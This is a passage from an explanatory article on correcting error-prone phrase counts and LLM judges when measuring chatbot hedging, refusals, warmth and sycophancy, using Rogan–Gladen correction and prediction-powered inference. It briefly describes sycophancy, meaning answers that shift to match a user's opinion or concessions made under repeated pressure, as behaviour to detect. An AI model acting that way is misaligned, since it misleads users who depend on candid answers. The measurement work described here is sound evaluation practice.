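For the old version of the chatbot, sensitivity is 0.75, specificity is 0.875 and the observed rate is 25%. The true rate is (0.25 + 0.875 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.875 − 1) = 0.125 / 0.625, or 20%. If the raters find the same sensitivity for the new version but a specificity of 0.75, its observed rate of 35% corresponds to a true rate of (0.35 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.50, also 20%. Both versions then hedge equally often, and the 10-point gap in observed rates comes entirely from additional false positives.

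If an evaluator had labelled only the old version's replies, the correction would have widened the false gap from 10 points to 16. With the old specificity, the new version's corrected rate is 0.225 / 0.625, or 36%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is always below 1 for an imperfect program, so dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go with real models. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. Its J was .38 on Qwen's answers and only .09 on Gemma's. The table gives estimates of Gemma's accuracy lead over Qwen, in percentage points.

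| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered estimate, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using shared error rates gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Using separate rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The prediction-powered method got the direction right but overestimated the lead. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, shared rates again produced a false gap, even though Fiedler couldn't detect a difference in J between the models. Failing to detect a difference therefore isn't enough to justify labelling only one version and applying its error rates to the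 other.

### What the correction costs in precision

The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{N} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

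Here $p$ is the observed rate among $N$ counted replies. The sensitivity, $q_1$, is estimated from $m_1$ replies that raters marked as hedged, and the specificity, $q_0$, from $m_0$ replies they marked as unhedged. Counting more replies shrinks only the first term. With 10,000 counted replies, the raw rate of 25% has a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but the corrected rate of 20%, calibrated on 200 hedged and 800 unhedged replies, has a margin of 3.8 points.

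Those 1,000 human labels would have given a better estimate on their own. If they come from a random sample, the share that raters marked as hedged estimates the true rate with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues found that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for a corrected automatic score to beat the human labels alone, even in the most favourable case, a true rate of 50%. At a true rate of 20%, both must reach about 0.89. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on votes from Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

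### Prediction-powered inference

The evaluator doesn't have to choose between the labels and the count. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the automatic score on many replies and adjusts it by the average error on the few that people have labelled. For a mean, the formula is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - f_j\right)$$

where $f$ is the program's label (1 for hedged, 0 for not), $y$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of replies with only an automatic label and $n$ the number with both. If the program flags 25% of 10,000 replies, and in a separate random sample of 1,000 it flags 25% while raters mark 20%, the estimate is 25% − 5% = 20%.

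With a mediocre counter, this basic formula gains nothing, because the program's own errors add as much noise as its labels remove. Fiedler describes a refinement, PPI++, that gives the program only as much weight as it deserves:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average human label, $\bar{f}_{\text{all}}$ is the program's average on the 10,000 replies, and $\bar{f}_{\text{labelled}}$ is its average on the labelled ones. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the basic formula, and setting it to 0 leaves the program out. For the hedge counter, the best value is about 0.5.

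| Method | Estimated hedging rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 25% | ±0.8 points |
| Count corrected for error rates | 20% | ±3.8 |
| Human labels alone | 20% | ±2.5 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 20% | ±2.5 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda \approx 0.5$ | 20% | ±2.1 |

With the counter, the 1,000 labels are as informative as about 1,400 labels without it. This is a modest saving, but the program costs almost nothing to run. A counter with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would make them as informative as about 2,900.

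Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that represents the replies being measured. Suppose the evaluator labels equal numbers of hedged and unhedged replies and forgets to weight them. The program would flag about 44% of that sample and raters would mark 50%, so the basic formula would raise the 25% to 31% instead of lowering it to 20%. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid with such a sample, provided sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. It is therefore useful when the only available labels come from an older collection with a different share of hedged replies.

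Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If raters barely agree, as Shaib's copy-editors barely agreed about slop, the labels aren't a reliable standard, and neither method can correct for that.

### Hedging, refusals, sycophancy and warmth

A count is enough when the claim is about the wording itself. To test whether a new version apologises less often when it refuses, an evaluator needs little more than a list of apologies and a check that the list is complete. A count can also work for softened claims and direct refusals, but the evaluator needs its error rates for each version because a list that works for one model may fail on another, as Zhang and colleagues' hedging list did.

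Wording can change so much between model versions that no correction can make the count usable. Some developers' models now hardly ever apologise when they refuse, so a program that detects refusals by their apologies might have a sensitivity of 0.04 and a specificity of 0.99. J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) would then be 0.03. Because the correction divides by J, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate would become an error of 33 points in the corrected rate.

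Detecting sycophancy and implied refusals requires a judge that receives the whole exchange and is itself checked against human judgement on each version. To test for sycophancy, an evaluator can also ask the chatbot the same question as two users with opposite opinions. An answer that changes to match the user's opinion is stronger evidence of sycophancy than praise is.

To test whether a model expresses uncertainty honestly, the evaluator needs questions with known answers. Suppose two versions write "probably" equally often, but the first is right 60% of the time when it uses the word and the second is right 95% of the time. The second is hedging claims that it could have stated plainly.

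Warmth can mean warm wording or its effect on the reader. Wang and colleagues told their language-model judge that standard apologies alone don't amount to high empathy, since it might otherwise give credit for "Sorry for the inconvenience". A phrase count would make the same mistake. But even their validated judge couldn't replace customers' ratings. It rated workers as about equally empathic regardless of why they had taken over a chat from the software. Customers' ratings, on a five-point scale, were 0.93 points lower than in comparable all-human chats when the software had handed over an upset customer, but showed no detectable drop when it had handed over a technical problem.

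This comparison isn't entirely fair to the judge, because it assessed only the worker's part of each chat, while customers rated the whole chat and only about 17% of chats received a rating. Still, an evaluator who claims that users find a new version warmer, or that readers will find a text tiresome or condescending, has to ask those users or readers.

### Long conversations

If a whole conversation gets a single yes-or-no score, a "yes" becomes more likely as the number of replies grows, just as it does when one label covers eight answers to a question. A program that wrongly flags a random 5% of harmless replies as sycophantic will flag 64% of harmless conversations with 20 replies, so a version of the model that keeps people talking longer would appear more sycophantic. Comparing rates per reply at the same point in the conversation avoids this.

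Later turns are also hard to compare because people who dislike a chatbot's answers may quit early, leaving mostly people who liked the earlier replies. Giving both versions the same scripted conversations removes this difference in who stays, but makes the conversations less realistic.

Replies in the same conversation tend to resemble one another, so 1,000 replies from 50 conversations contain less information than 1,000 from separate conversations. With 20 replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.2 between replies in the same conversation, the 1,000 replies are equivalent to about $1000/(1 + 19 \times 0.2) \approx 208$ independent ones. The evaluator should calculate margins of error by resampling whole conversations, and should label more conversations rather than more replies from each.

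Lexara scores each reply based on the turns before it, which shows where a conversation goes wrong. Palani and Setlur acknowledge that this doesn't measure how many turns a user needs to get an acceptable chart or how often the chatbot corrects itself. Testing a claim that a model gives in under repeated pressure similarly requires a label for the whole conversation, because each concession may look reasonable on its own.

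### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for model judges applies equally well to phrase counts. Evaluators who follow it state whether a figure is raw or corrected, how many labels the correction used, and whether the labels came from one model or from each. They also report sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals for every model, the difference in J between models, and the sources of uncertainty the intervals cover. If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking the method with the most favourable result. For a phrase count, the report should also include the full cue list, the matching rules, the part of the reply searched, the sampling settings, the agreement between raters and the result for length alone.

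With 1,000 random replies labelled from each version of the chatbot, the developer could report that the share of replies with a listed hedge rose from 25% to 35% after the update, while the estimated share that soften a claim stayed at 20%. The prediction-powered estimate of the change is zero, give or take about 3 points, which rules out the 5-point rise that would have blocked the update. The cue list falls short of the 0.85 pass mark because its sensitivity is 0.75 on both versions and its specificity fell to 0.75 on the new one. The developer can release the update but shouldn't use that list alone to judge the next one.
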